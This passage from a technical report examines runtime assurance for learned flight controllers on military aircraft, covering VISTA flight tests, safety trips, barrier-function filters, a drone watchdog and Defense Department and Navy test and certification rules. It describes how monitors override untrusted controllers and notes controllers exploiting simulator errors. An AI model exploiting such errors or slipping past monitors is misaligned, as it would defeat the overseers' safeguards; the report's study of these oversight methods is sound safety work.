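A geofence is a boundary that the monitor keeps the aircraft from crossing. An aircraft flying at 200 m/s with a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s² turns with a radius of 2 km. If it is flying straight at the boundary and the backup takes half a second to respond, the monitor must act 2.1 km before the edge. If the aircraft carries missiles that can fly 20 km, the monitor must also block any release within 20 km of the edge. Even then, the claim that only enemies are inside the area depends on intelligence, which may be wrong or an hour out of date.

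A weapon interlock blocks the release command unless certain conditions hold. Keeping a missile on its rail requires no aerodynamic model, so the interlock is much easier to verify than a recovery manoeuvre. But all its checks must happen before release. The White House memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, and once a missile is in flight, corrective action may be impossible. An interlock could also block shots at any aircraft that broadcasts a friendly signal, though this would not have saved the fighter with the broken transmitter.

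Human authorization makes the weapon semi-autonomous if the operator chooses the individual target or a specific group. Under the directive, a particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. An interlock can confirm that an approval has arrived and matches the target, so the envelope can assure that the drone never fires without approval. The operator's judgement is only an added safeguard. If the operator catches nine in ten of the drone's mistakes, attacks on friendly aircraft fall from 0.002 to 0.0002 per hour, which is still 200 times the target rate. An operator who sees only the drone's own label for the aircraft may catch far fewer. Authorization also needs a radio link, which CSIS notes can be cut by electronic warfare, terrain or distance. The drone must then either hold fire, which is risky in combat, or act alone.

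A monitor cannot check some safeguards. For example, the directive classifies certain homing missiles as semi-autonomous even though they rely on tactics and procedures to keep other targets out of the seeker's view.

A narrower mission can remove the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft. An unarmed drone cannot shoot anything down, and the directive does not apply to it. A drone that defends a ship only against objects approaching at more than 1,000 m/s can measure speed instead of judging identity, since friendly fighters do not fly that fast, but it does not stop slower missiles.

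### Claims that still need a credible simulator

A programme can accept a cruder training simulator for physical limits, and for any rule of conduct that an interlock can enforce, if it has good evidence that the override works. For target identification, it needs evidence about the controller itself. Testers can collect much of this without simulation by flying friendly aircraft, with their transmitters on and off, past the drone's sensors. They would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake to be 95% confident that the controller misidentifies fewer than 1 in 1,000. Replaying recorded sensor data would be cheaper, but a recording cannot show what the sensors would have picked up if the controller had turned for a better view.

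The encounters would also have to include friendly aircraft approaching from the east. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing autonomous systems warns that black-box components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. Testers who do not know that direction affects the controller's behaviour have little reason to vary it. They might learn this from the training scenarios, so the simulator's records are useful even to a programme that relies on live tests.

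Claims about success against a real enemy depend most on simulation. A test range may not have an adversary's newest fighter. Testers cannot safely fire dozens of live missiles at aircraft flying close together, and they cannot copy countermeasures that the enemy has kept secret. The directive still requires realistic testing and confidence that the weapon works against adversaries who adapt. Live trials remain necessary, but testers have to simulate the parts of the threat that they cannot reproduce on a range. The override does not reduce the need for that simulation to be credible.

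The training simulator also matters more for these threats, because live tests may not expose its mistakes. A controller can exploit errors in a simulated opponent just as it can exploit errors in a simulated wing. If the opponent always breaks left when a missile approaches, the controller will learn to rely on that habit, and its wins will be a poor guide to real combat. Testers can guard against this by using a separate simulation with a different opponent, but both simulations may draw on the same intelligence estimate. If analysts put the range of an enemy missile at 40 km when it is really 60 km, the controller may learn to wait at 50 km, and the second simulation will also show that distance as safe. The error may then stay hidden until the aircraft meets the real missile.

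## Flight tests of untrusted autonomy under an override

Learned controllers have been flying the X-62A VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft) with people on board since December 2022. The aircraft is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California has used it to evaluate flight control software for more than two decades. Its recent flights come close to testing the argument about simulators, because the teams ran software they did not trust under an override that was already old and well tested.

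### Safety trips and a safety pilot

VISTA's override is a set of "safety trips" dating from the late 1990s. The Air Current reported that they monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve.

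Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) explain in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* that VISTA confines experiments to a smaller flight envelope than an F-16 can handle. The margin between the two envelopes gives the pilot time to recover. The pendulum in the early simplex demonstrations also had one envelope inside another.

The trips also resemble a simplex architecture in that they work the same way whatever software produced the command. But they limit individual measurements, such as angle of attack, sideslip, load and roll rate, and nobody has used those limits to compute a set of states from which the backup is proven to recover. The case for the trips rests on their long record. The final backup is a pilot, whose behaviour no one can verify mathematically but who can look out of the window and notice a hazard that the designers never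 listed.

As Hobbs and colleagues describe them, the trips do not detect the ground or other aircraft. In the altitude example, an aircraft descending steadily at 100 m/s could pass 450 m with its load and angle of attack well within limits, and only the safety pilot would stop it. Test teams therefore set a minimum altitude high enough to rule out hitting the terrain.

Gray called the learned controllers "completely unproven robots". He said the school had rated every one of their flights "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

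### Dogfights over Edwards

The best-known flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Its controllers learned by flying "billions" of simulated engagements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In a 2020 contest held entirely in simulation, the winning controller beat an F-16 pilot five times out of five. The Washington Times (2024) reported that this controller had not yet learned to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

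VISTA made 12 flights under learned control between 1 and 16 December 2022, divided between ACE and a programme of the Air Force Research Laboratory. ACE's controllers flew close-range combat against simulated opponents, while the laboratory's flew one-on-one engagements beyond visual range, also against a simulated opponent. Engineers could replace one programme's software with the other's in minutes, and pilots sometimes completed tests for both within hours. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems. It mentioned "some differences compared to simulation-based results" but did not describe them.

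In September 2023, VISTA flew against a real, piloted F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If 1,200 miles an hour was the closing speed, the aircraft were about 1.1 seconds apart at that distance. The designers of the Navy's ground-collision warning allow a pilot 1.3 seconds to respond, so on a true collision course the safety pilot would have had to act before the aircraft came that close.

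Over ACE's 21 test flights, its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. Kohler does not say how often the automatic trips activated.

This record is good but short. Even if no pilot had used the switch on any of the 21 flights, the rule of three would give 95% confidence only that fewer than one flight in seven needs it. The software also kept changing, so the flights did not all test the same controller. The override was not the only protection, because the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a member of the ACE team, monitored the software for compliance with safety and training rules before takeoff. If that work reduced the number of dangerous commands, it also reduced how often anyone needed the override.

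### Evading simulated missiles

In autumn 2025, students at the Test Pilot School flew controllers that had learned to evade missiles, in a project called Have Remy. The school ran it with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development arm. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin trained dozens of controllers in simplified simulations, using domain randomisation. The best then moved through simulators of low, medium and high fidelity. At the last stage, students sat in a simulated cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they were about to fly.

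At least five controllers flew the aircraft, over about half a dozen flights. The crew took off manually, chose a controller and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. The controller then had to dodge a missile that existed only in a simulation linked to the aircraft. A run ended when the controller dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded its safety parameters. The crew then took over and either landed or set up another run. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points.

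Most of the manoeuvres matched expectations, but some looked unlike anything a fighter pilot would do. In one run the crew expected the aircraft to bank left and pull, but it banked right and pushed, and they floated out of their seats before it dived. A reward function that omits the crew's comfort does not penalise such a manoeuvre in training.

Lockheed Martin's engineers recreated the observed behaviour in simulation, corrected the software and sent updates to the aircraft within hours. They also tested algorithms that measure how closely a controller's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. Three participants told Aerospace America that the controllers had moved successfully to real flight. They were judging their own method, though, and neither they nor the company gave a figure for the remaining gap between simulation and flight. The Learjet flights had already shown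 that this gap can be large even when the model looked accurate.

A later campaign replaced some of the simulated inputs with real ones. In August 2026, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* reported 27 intercepts of a live target under AI control. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* identifies the campaign as Have Heat and its sensor as an infrared pod.

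| Campaign on VISTA | Flights | Opponent or threat |
|---|---|---|
| ACE and Air Force Research Laboratory, December 2022 | 12 | Simulated aircraft |
| ACE in total | 21 | Simulated aircraft, then a crewed F-16 |
| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | About 6 | Simulated missile |
| Have Heat, reported August 2026 | 8 | Live target, tracked by a real sensor |

### A hazard analysis of a guarded neural network

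In all these campaigns, a safety pilot was the final safeguard. Hobbs and colleagues studied a proposed test, Have Leash, that would add a formal override. A neural network would fly VISTA or a Learjet into formation behind a crewed lead aircraft. A filter based on control barrier functions would keep the two aircraft apart and inside the test range, and the safety trips and a safety pilot would remain as backups.

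The researchers used a method called systems theoretic process analysis, which looks for accidents that can happen even when no part breaks. They first listed five kinds of accident and six hazards that could lead to them. They then drew a diagram of every command and report passed between the people, computers and aircraft. For each signal, they considered what would happen if it were wrong, missing, badly timed, or too long or short. If a case could lead to a hazard, they called it an unsafe control action, looked for its causes, and wrote a requirement to prevent it.

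| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network proposes a command that would break a safety limit or set off a trip | Training ignored those limits | Penalise violations in training, or train with the filter running |
| The filter sends an unsafe command | A false position report | Check that inputs are reasonable, and alert the pilot if not |
| The filter responds too late | The calculation overran | Finish within part of the time allotted to each cycle |
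| The filter sends nothing | No safe command exists | Alert the pilot |
| The trips hand over control needlessly | Sensor noise close to a limit | Keep the network and filter inside the limits despite noise |

Hobbs and colleagues suggest ending a training run whenever the simulated aircraft crosses a trip limit. This works only if the simulator predicts loads and angles well enough to show when a real trip would occur. If it predicts them badly, the trips will keep the real aircraft safe but repeatedly end tests before anyone has collected useful data. Hobbs and colleagues count a failed mission as an accident, partly because the crew must then take the risk of flying again.

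The analysis also shows that the layers can interfere with each other. The filter has to act before the trips do, or the test will end early, but if it acts much too soon, the test won't show what the network would have done. Hobbs and colleagues did not settle how large the gap between filter and trips should be, and they left later designers to set acceptable rates for missed dangers and false alarms. An earlier VISTA project, Have Raider, used a simple way to study interventions. Its automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, while the safety pilot provided the actual protection.

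The team planned to run every scenario in simulation before flying it, and could begin with a simulated lead aircraft. It would test the filter with both a scripted controller and the network. All five test objectives included validating simulation data, and two covered networks trained with and without the filter.

### A filter on a full-size jet

A filter of this family flew on VISTA in September 2024, but it supervised a human pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test points over five flights. In several of them the pilot tried to break the limits.

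The filter blends two commands. Let ℓ be the pilot's command, b(x) the command of a backup that makes a level 180-degree turn, and h the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if the backup took over immediately. The aircraft then receives

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,\ell+\lambda\,b(x),\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}$$

where β sets how abruptly control passes to the backup. Far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. This avoids the optimisation that Mehmood and colleagues objected to, since there is nothing for the computer to fail to solve.

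The aircraft stayed inside a geofence and between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, while the pilot tried to fly through both altitude limits. The filter held the commanded load between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured load overshot by fractions of a g because the actuator model was too simple. Singletary and colleagues still report a 100% success rate on the test points, and they suggest adding a margin or using a better actuator model to address the overshoot. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, which the filter did not control, and they propose further limits to prevent this.

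Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on the model, which treated the aircraft as a point and ignored wind. These flights are therefore further evidence that an override shifts the need for accuracy to its own model. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) guarded a learned controller this way, but only in simulation, using a model of VISTA built from flight-test data.

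### A watchdog for small drones

An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot on board, so a test team needs an automatic backup. The Johns Hopkins laboratory had built one by 2015 for a Pentagon test programme called TACE (Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments). *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) describes two components on the drone. A "watchdog" checks the drone's behaviour against rules the testers set, and a "stimulator" feeds it simulated sensor readings so that it reacts to aircraft that are not there.

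When the drone breaks a rule, the watchdog sends the autopilot a preset response, such as circling. The watchdog is on board, so it keeps working if the radio link fails. At the Army's Aberdeen test centre, the team wrote scenarios meant to lead a small drone into forbidden areas or too close to real vehicles. They also tested a limit on bank angle and whether ground controllers could take over. In one run, the drone kept clear of the real vehicles while interacting with a simulated one.

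Scheidt and colleagues call this "guaranteed safe testing", but the guarantee depends on testers drawing each line well inside the true boundary, because a watchdog that reacts only after a drone has crossed a line needs room beyond it. Lowman and Van Besien (2017) presented ways to formally verify the watchdog's safety models. By 2024 the Air Force was using TACE for runtime assurance on its autonomy testbeds, according to ExecutiveGov.

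TACE combined a watchdog, which could override the autonomy software, with simulated aircraft. The watchdog made it safe to fly software whose decisions nobody could predict, and the simulated aircraft gave that software a complicated situation to react to. Testers could then compare the recorded flight with their earlier simulations.

### Faster flights and better simulators

The override let teams fly less-proven software sooner. An official in the Air Force Research Laboratory's programme credited the safety trips with letting the team change a controller and fly it again within hours, "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues". DARPA skipped a planned phase with smaller aircraft and estimated that VISTA had saved at least a year. Both claims come from the programmes themselves, and DARPA's estimate is for VISTA as a whole, including its safety pilot and new computers. The trips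 had existed for decades, so the programmes did not have to pay to develop them.

There is much less evidence that the override led teams to accept worse simulators. The strongest example for this is Have Remy, which trained its controllers in simplified simulations. But its engineers chose simple simulations because they expected randomisation to make the controllers robust, and they used a high-fidelity simulator to select which controllers would fly. None of the programmes gave the override as a reason to do without a good simulator.

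Spending on simulation continued, with the Air Force Research Laboratory helping to pay for a digital test environment alongside the changes to VISTA. KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader for a historic* reported that engineers fed flight data back into the simulator. Gray said that until a controller flies, "It's all guesswork". The laboratory also used the data to improve its models of aircraft. DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, aims, among other things, to make model development faster and more predictive.

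This suggests a different role for runtime assurance from the one in the original argument. Because it makes early flights safe, a team can start with a simulator that is wrong in places and use those flights to find the errors. The simulator can be less credible at the first flight, provided the team measures the differences between simulation and flight and corrects them before relying on the simulator for anything else.

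### Safe to test and fit for service

As commandant of the Test Pilot School in 2024, James Valpiani said that ACE had shown machine learning could fly "safely and responsibly". In July 2026, as a DARPA programme manager, he said that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI". The statements are compatible because a test flight can be safe for the aircraft and its crew without showing that the controller can be relied on in a war.

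VISTA's low-risk rating depends on the conditions of the test. The plan for Have Leash assumed daylight, clear weather, scenarios prepared in advance and no enemy, and any surprise would end the test. A combat aircraft has to continue through surprises, and an uncrewed one would have to do so without a safety pilot. VISTA's record therefore provides little evidence of how safe the same controllers would be with only an automatic backup. The trips also kept the controllers inside part of the F-16's envelope, so the flights provide no evidence of their behavior outside it.

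The flights also do not establish how well the controllers fight. ACE's managers classified the results of the first dogfights, although Fortune (2024) reported that some versions were already beating human pilots. Participants in Have Remy said they aimed to test the training method, and some scenarios gave the controller no possible escape. Even 100 successful evasions in a row would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the controller fails fewer than 3 times in 100 against that simulated missile. An error in the missile model would affect the flight test just as it affected training.

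*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists what VISTA's flights had left out: real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and any mission other than air combat. The infrared intercepts of 2026 have begun to add real sensors. DARPA is also moving its tests to a group of standard-fleet F-16s. DARPA (2026) reported the first tests of a learned controller on one of these aircraft, which lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. More aircraft will allow tests with several jets at once, against harder opponents. The switch will protect the crews during those tests, but evidence that a controller is ready for combat will have to come from how it performs when the pilot does not take over.

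## How airworthiness and test authorities have treated the argument

The Pentagon's developmental test office recommends runtime assurance for flying untrusted software safely. But neither its guidance on runtime assurance and simulation nor the Pentagon's operational testing rules address whether an override lets a programme train its controller in a cruder simulator. Two researchers have proposed that the US Navy certify autonomous behaviour based on an override, but the Navy had no standard for doing so when they wrote.

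An official who relies on an override to protect a test flight does so for a few hours, over a test range, with people watching. Certifying the controller on the same grounds means relying on the override for years of service. To relax the requirements on the training simulator, the official must also decide what the simulator's errors can still affect once the override is in place.

The documents also differ in authority. Slides on test policy from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, explain that instructions and manuals set requirements, while guidebooks describe how to meet them. For programmes on its oversight list, the operational test office (DOT&E) must approve any exception to the manuals discussed here.

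| Authority | Override to protect tests | Override as grounds for certifying the controller | Override as grounds for a cruder training simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental test office (2025 guidebook) | Recommended | Its data may support certification | Not addressed in the guidance on runtime assurance or simulation |
| Operational test office (2024 manuals) | Not addressed, though fielded systems should have safer modes | No procedures yet for reinforcement learning | Not addressed |
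| Naval airworthiness officials | Earlier refuelling demonstrations also relied on human supervision | Proposed by researchers, with no Navy standard as of 2023 | Not addressed in the proposal |

### Bolder developmental tests

In its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the software under test that can step in and guide the vehicle to a fail-safe condition. The wrapper works with any algorithm that fits its interface and can recover the vehicle so testing can resume. Testers can therefore explore extreme conditions they would otherwise approach slowly or avoid. As an example, the department cites the watchdog that the Johns Hopkins laboratory built for small drones.

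The department also lists drawbacks. The override makes the system more complex, uses computing time and adds verification work. Finding the "multidimensional safety boundary" and checking the aircraft against it in real time is a significant challenge. If the boundary depends on speed, height, descent rate, bank angle, weight and the slope of the ground, ten values of each give a million combinations. Engineers have to establish which of these are safe, and the monitor has to determine many times a second which one matches the aircraft's current state.

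The department wants the wrapper to be deterministic but suggests that machine learning could help it detect anomalies. A trained network can be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and still be very hard to verify. A programme that followed both suggestions could end up with a monitor as difficult to assure as the controller, which was Cofer's worry about overrides in general. The department also says that runtime assurance ensures ethical deployment by enforcing safety constraints, but this holds only for harms that engineers can write down as constraints, which excludes the friendly-fire attack in the earlier example.

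On certification, the department claims only that data from the override can help to show that a system complies with safety standards. For instance, a log of every intervention over 300 flight hours would help an official estimate how often the controller needs its backup. The department adds that such data help with "accreditation", but it means accreditation of the autonomous system and does not mention the simulator that trained the system.

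### Accredited simulation all the same

In the same guidebook, the department recommends accredited test environments, high-fidelity simulation of complex scenarios, and running the aircraft's actual software inside the simulation where practical. It also advises testers to keep the models up to date. Even then, the department regards simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement for it.

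Its advice on statistics adds that a simulation should match the variability of live results as well as their average, which matters for rare failures. Suppose that the lowest point of a recovery averages 30 m above the floor, both in flight and in simulation, and that these heights follow a bell curve. If the real standard deviation is 15 m, about 1 recovery in 44 will go below the floor. A simulation with the same average but a standard deviation of 7.5 m would predict about 1 in 32,000.

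The guidance does allow simple models. The department suggests starting with them and refining them as testers work out which behaviours they need to evaluate, so that effort goes where the least is known. A programme could cite this advice to defend a crude simulator, although the department offers it as a way to save resources and does not make it conditional on having an override. The advice also concerns simulation for testing, so applying it to a training simulator would need further justification.

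A programme that wanted to make the argument openly could use an assurance case, which the department recommends for organising evidence. Engineers break a claim such as "the aircraft will stay above 150 m" into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. They also record "defeaters", or reasons the claim might be false. One smaller claim might be that no error in the training simulator can lower the aircraft's minimum height. An obvious defeater is that the simulator and the monitor might take their lift values from the same table. The engineers would then have to show that the tables are separate or that flight tests have confirmed the values. An official could accept or reject these specific claims, although the assurance case would not settle how much credibility the simulator needs.

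### Lighter tests for isolated software

The guidebook comes closest to the argument in its discussion of code isolation, keeping critical software separate from the rest so that a fault in one cannot spread to the other. Testers can then give changes to noncritical software a "streamlined, limited" evaluation and reserve their most thorough testing for the critical modules. The department expects this to speed up the testing of most software changes.

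A supporter of cruder simulators could similarly argue that the monitor and the backup are critical but the learned controller is not, so the controller and everything used to make it deserve lighter treatment.

The controller is hard to classify as noncritical. The department cites flight control systems as an example of safety-critical software, and a learned controller that moves the control surfaces closely resembles one. An override might justify moving it out of that class. However, the department also lists mission-critical code among the software that may need to be separated from noncritical code, and a controller that has to win a dogfight is critical to the mission whatever the monitor does. The lighter treatment suits a learned function whose failure would matter little to safety or the mission, such as one that chooses a fuel-saving route home.

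The department also recommends isolating critical software from noncritical software by using separate development platforms and environments. A team that built its monitor and trained its controller on the same simulation platform would not be following that recommendation, even if the two programs ran on separate computers in the aircraft.

### Operational test rules that leave out reinforcement learning

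The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning for now. Test procedures are most mature for supervised learning.

On a plain reading, the manual covers a network that learned to recognise fighters in infrared images from labelled pictures, but not a network on the same aircraft that learned to manoeuvre it by trial and error, or reinforcement learning. Testers would have detailed procedures for the recogniser but would have to devise their own for the controller. The exclusion does not exempt the aircraft from operational testing. The department's separate manual on simulation makes no exception for reinforcement learning, and its directive on autonomous weapons still requires realistic tests.

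The rules for supervised learning suggest what the department might one day require of training simulators. They allow training data to be real, synthetic or a mixture, but the data "should be operationally representative", and the programme must document their quality, suitability and limitations. Similar rules for reinforcement learning would directly require a training simulator to be realistic, with or without an override. The simulator in the friendly-fire example, where friendly aircraft always came from the west, would probably fail that requirement.

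Programme managers must also give operational testers access to the model's training data and technical specifications, and contracts should secure access to the training methods. For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, the equivalent would be the simulator's scenarios and reward function.

A programme could cite the manual's use of risk to support the argument. Test organisations decide how much to test partly based on risk assessments, so an override that makes a crash less likely could reasonably lead them to fly fewer tests of crash risk. But the assessments also cover risks to the mission, which such an override does little to reduce.

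The manual's procedures do not mention runtime assurance by name. The nearest equivalent is a requirement that test organisations support monitoring of the system after fielding, for example through automatic disengagement and the ability to return to "prior versions or safer modes". Testers must also evaluate whether a system is "governable", which includes being able to disengage it when it behaves in unintended ways. An override would help a programme meet this requirement, but it would also need testing, and the Department of Defense does not reduce its scrutiny of anything else because a system has one.

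### Simulation that replaces live tests

On a plain reading, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) does not apply to a simulator used only for training, whether or not the aircraft has an override. The manual covers simulations that help supply test results in place of live data, while a training simulator produces the controller that is being tested.

A programme therefore has little reason under this manual to cite its monitor as grounds for not accrediting its training simulator, because it does not need an exemption. The department's general instruction on simulation, 5000.61, is broader, and the argument is easier to make there because the instruction calls for balancing effort against risk.

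The operational test agency must accredit the training simulator if the programme also wants to use it for test results, such as how often the controller evades a missile that nobody can safely fire at it. Before doing so, the agency must set criteria, including how much uncertainty is acceptable. These requirements apply even if a runtime assurance system can override the controller.

The department also forbids testers from validating a simulation with the data that engineers used to create, fit or train it. This rule affects programs that, like the X-62A, fly early and use the results to correct the simulator. If a team records 60 flights and uses 40 of them to adjust drag and control delays, only the other 20 can count towards validation. If it uses all 60 to adjust the simulator, the simulator will improve, but the team will have no independent evidence of how good it is.

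More simulation runs do not make up for missing flight data. The department distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as the number of runs grows, from systematic uncertainty, which does not. In the altitude example, a simulator that overstates the pull-up acceleration puts the bottom of each recovery 50 m too high. If random gusts scatter the simulated results with a standard deviation of 20 m, the average of 100 runs has a standard error of 2 m, and 10,000 runs reduce that to 0.2 m, but the average is still 50 m too high.

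### Accreditation by region

The manual extends accreditation only to the operating conditions testers have checked. This rule gives runtime assurance a possible use, although the manual does not mention it. If a monitor reliably keeps an aircraft out of certain conditions, testers have less reason to check the simulation there.

A test team might plan to compare simulation with flight at every combination of five speeds, four heights and eight angles of attack, 160 in all. If the monitor keeps the aircraft out of the four highest angles, 80 remain. A well-designed test would need far fewer flights than combinations in either case, but the monitor would still halve the region to cover.

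This version of the argument is sounder than the general claim that an override makes simulator errors harmless. The simulation still has to be as good as before, but only over a smaller region, and it also has to represent the monitor correctly. The benefit disappears if the aircraft needs the upper angles to win, because testers would then have to evaluate it there.

The same rule makes it harder to obtain evidence about the override from simulation. A backup takes over at the edge of the safety envelope, where live data are scarce and even the developers of Auto GCAS relied on a model. A programme that used such a model for official results would be extrapolating, and the Department of Defense warns that a lack of live data may prevent accreditation in some parts of the envelope. Testers may use a physical law to extend results from one region to another, as long as they understand the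 model's limits and quantify the uncertainty.

Suppose flights at 100 m/s establish that the aircraft pulls up at between 19 and 21 m/s². With the half-second delay, the altitude formula gives a recovery of between 288 and 313 m at that speed, a range of 25 m. At 200 m/s, it gives between 1,052 and 1,153 m, a range of about 100 m. The same physics applies at both speeds, but the uncertainty is four times as large at the higher one. The calculation also assumes that the acceleration is the same at both speeds, which only a flight at 200 m/s could confirm.

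### Rules due for revision

The Pentagon had planned to revise its weapon test policies by the end of 2026. In July 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* page still listed both operational test manuals with their original date of 9 December 2024 and no changes. An instruction the department issued that month still directed testers to Instruction 5000.98, the parent policy of both manuals.

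The July list included a February 2026 manual on developmental testing of cyber security, but no manual on developmental testing of autonomous systems. Developmental testers still had general test policy and guidebooks on autonomous systems and on AI (for AI, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, 2025). If the department extends the operational manual to reinforcement learning, it will have to decide whether "operationally representative" applies to a training simulator and whether an override makes any difference.

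### A naval proposal to certify what an aircraft will not do

Naval Air Systems Command decides whether the US Navy's aircraft are safe to fly. Specialists in each technical area compare an aircraft with established standards and identify the risks, and an official then accepts or rejects the remaining risk. The standards assume that a person is flying or supervising the aircraft.

Costello and Xu, in *Using a run time assurance approach for certifying autonomy within naval aviation*, look for a way to certify an aircraft without that person. Donald Costello is a Navy test pilot who teaches at the Naval Academy, and Huan Xu is an aerospace engineer at the University of Maryland. They suggest establishing what an autonomous aircraft will not do, because the usual process of trying to establish what it will do in every possible condition would take too much time and money. Inside a defined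 clearance envelope, the aircraft may behave in ways nobody can predict exactly. If it reaches the edge, a monitor switches it to predictable behaviour and sends it to a known safe position.

The test case is refuelling in flight. A Navy tanker trails a hose with a basket, called a drogue, on the end. The receiving aircraft has to push its probe into a coupler at the drogue's centre with an error of less than four inches. Turbulence and the air that the receiver pushes ahead of it can both move the drogue at the last moment.

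Costello and Xu define a "corridor of autonomy" relative to the tanker and a "cone of happiness" relative to the drogue. The corridor is a cylinder with a radius of 5 feet that extends 10 feet in front of and behind the best refuelling point. The receiving aircraft's vision system may identify only objects inside the corridor as the drogue, so it should not mistake the tanker's exhaust nozzles for a target. The cone widens backward from the coupler, which is 8 inches across. The receiver may keep steering itself only while the tip of its probe stays inside the cone. Otherwise it slows down and returns to a waiting position 5 to 20 feet behind the drogue.

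At a distance x behind the coupler, the radius of such a cone in inches is

$$r(x)=4+x\tan\theta$$

Costello and Xu leave its dimensions to flight tests. If the angle θ were 10 degrees, the probe could be about 25 inches off centre when 10 feet away, but only about 5 inches off when 5 inches away.

The case suits runtime assurance because the backup's task is simple. If the receiver closes on the drogue at 3 feet per second, takes half a second to react and slows at 2 feet per second squared, it stops closing within 3.75 feet. The drogue trails about 42 feet behind the tanker's refuelling pod, which leaves plenty of room to avoid the tanker.

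The monitor's estimate of the drogue's position is a weaker point. Satellite navigation gives the receiver's position relative to the tanker, but the cone depends on where the vision system locates the drogue. If that system places the coupler 12 inches to one side, on the rim of the drogue, the monitor will centre the cone on the rim and approve a path into it. The corridor would not reveal the error, because 12 inches is well within its 5-foot radius. Jackson and colleagues described the same problem in cars.

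### A missed refuelling

Costello and Xu's refueling case tests the premise that poor performance is less serious than an accident, although they do not discuss how the controller would learn to refuel or how good its training simulator would have to be. A controller trained in a simulator that misrepresents how the drogue moves will often leave the cone and have to start again. Each failed attempt is safe in itself, but an aircraft over the ocean may need the fuel to reach land.

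If the aircraft has enough fuel for five independent attempts, a well-trained controller that succeeds nine times in ten would miss all five about once in 100,000 refuellings. One that was trained in a poor simulator and succeeds half the time would miss all five once in 32. The aircraft would then run out of fuel even if the monitor worked perfectly on every attempt. A certification official would therefore have grounds to ask about the controller's success rate as well as its envelope, and predicting that rate from simulation would require a credible model of the drogue.

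### From proposal to Navy policy

Costello and Xu state that their proposal does not represent the Navy's position. The proposal contains no flight data. They report that flight clearance experts in the Defense Department, NASA and industry thought the approach was a likely way to clear a limited envelope. However, the Navy still needed standards for the hardware, software and safety monitors, along with agreed methods of showing compliance. More work was also needed on emergencies, equipment failures, sensor limits and cyber intrusion.

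The Navy had already allowed uncrewed refuelling as a demonstration. NASA and DARPA ran a refuelling programme in 2006, and the Navy's uncrewed X-47B refuelled in 2015. Both flew under temporary clearances with many precautions and with a person in control or supervising. Costello and Xu wanted a permanent clearance with fewer precautions. Demonstrations have continued since, and in December 2025 the Navy launched a BQM-177A target drone in an exercise on teaming crewed and uncrewed aircraft, according to Seapower's *Navy Demonstrates AI-enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026). A successful demonstration does not provide the standards that a permanent clearance requires.

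Before their refuelling study, Costello and Xu addressed the same problem for a large helicopter landing at an unprepared site, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*. Navy pilots judge such a site by its size and slope, the wind, the elevation, the escape route and the power available. The researchers turned this judgement into a formal specification and checked it with a theorem prover, software that tests whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. They then wrote a protocol that would let the helicopter choose only a site that met every requirement. Four senior naval officers agreed that the protocol was an adequate model of a qualified pilot if its assumptions were valid. Those assumptions include some of the hardest judgements, so much of the evidence would still have to come from outside the proof.

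The idea has since reached a wider group. The University of Maryland's *Donald Bucket Costello III* page lists a 2023 framework for certifying autonomous naval aircraft, which Costello wrote with R. Adams. The framework grew out of a meeting where certification experts from government, industry and universities worked through a hypothetical case. The National Airworthiness Council's working group on AI endorsed the results, which suggests professional support but does not clear an aircraft to fly.

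### The Air Force, the Army and Britain

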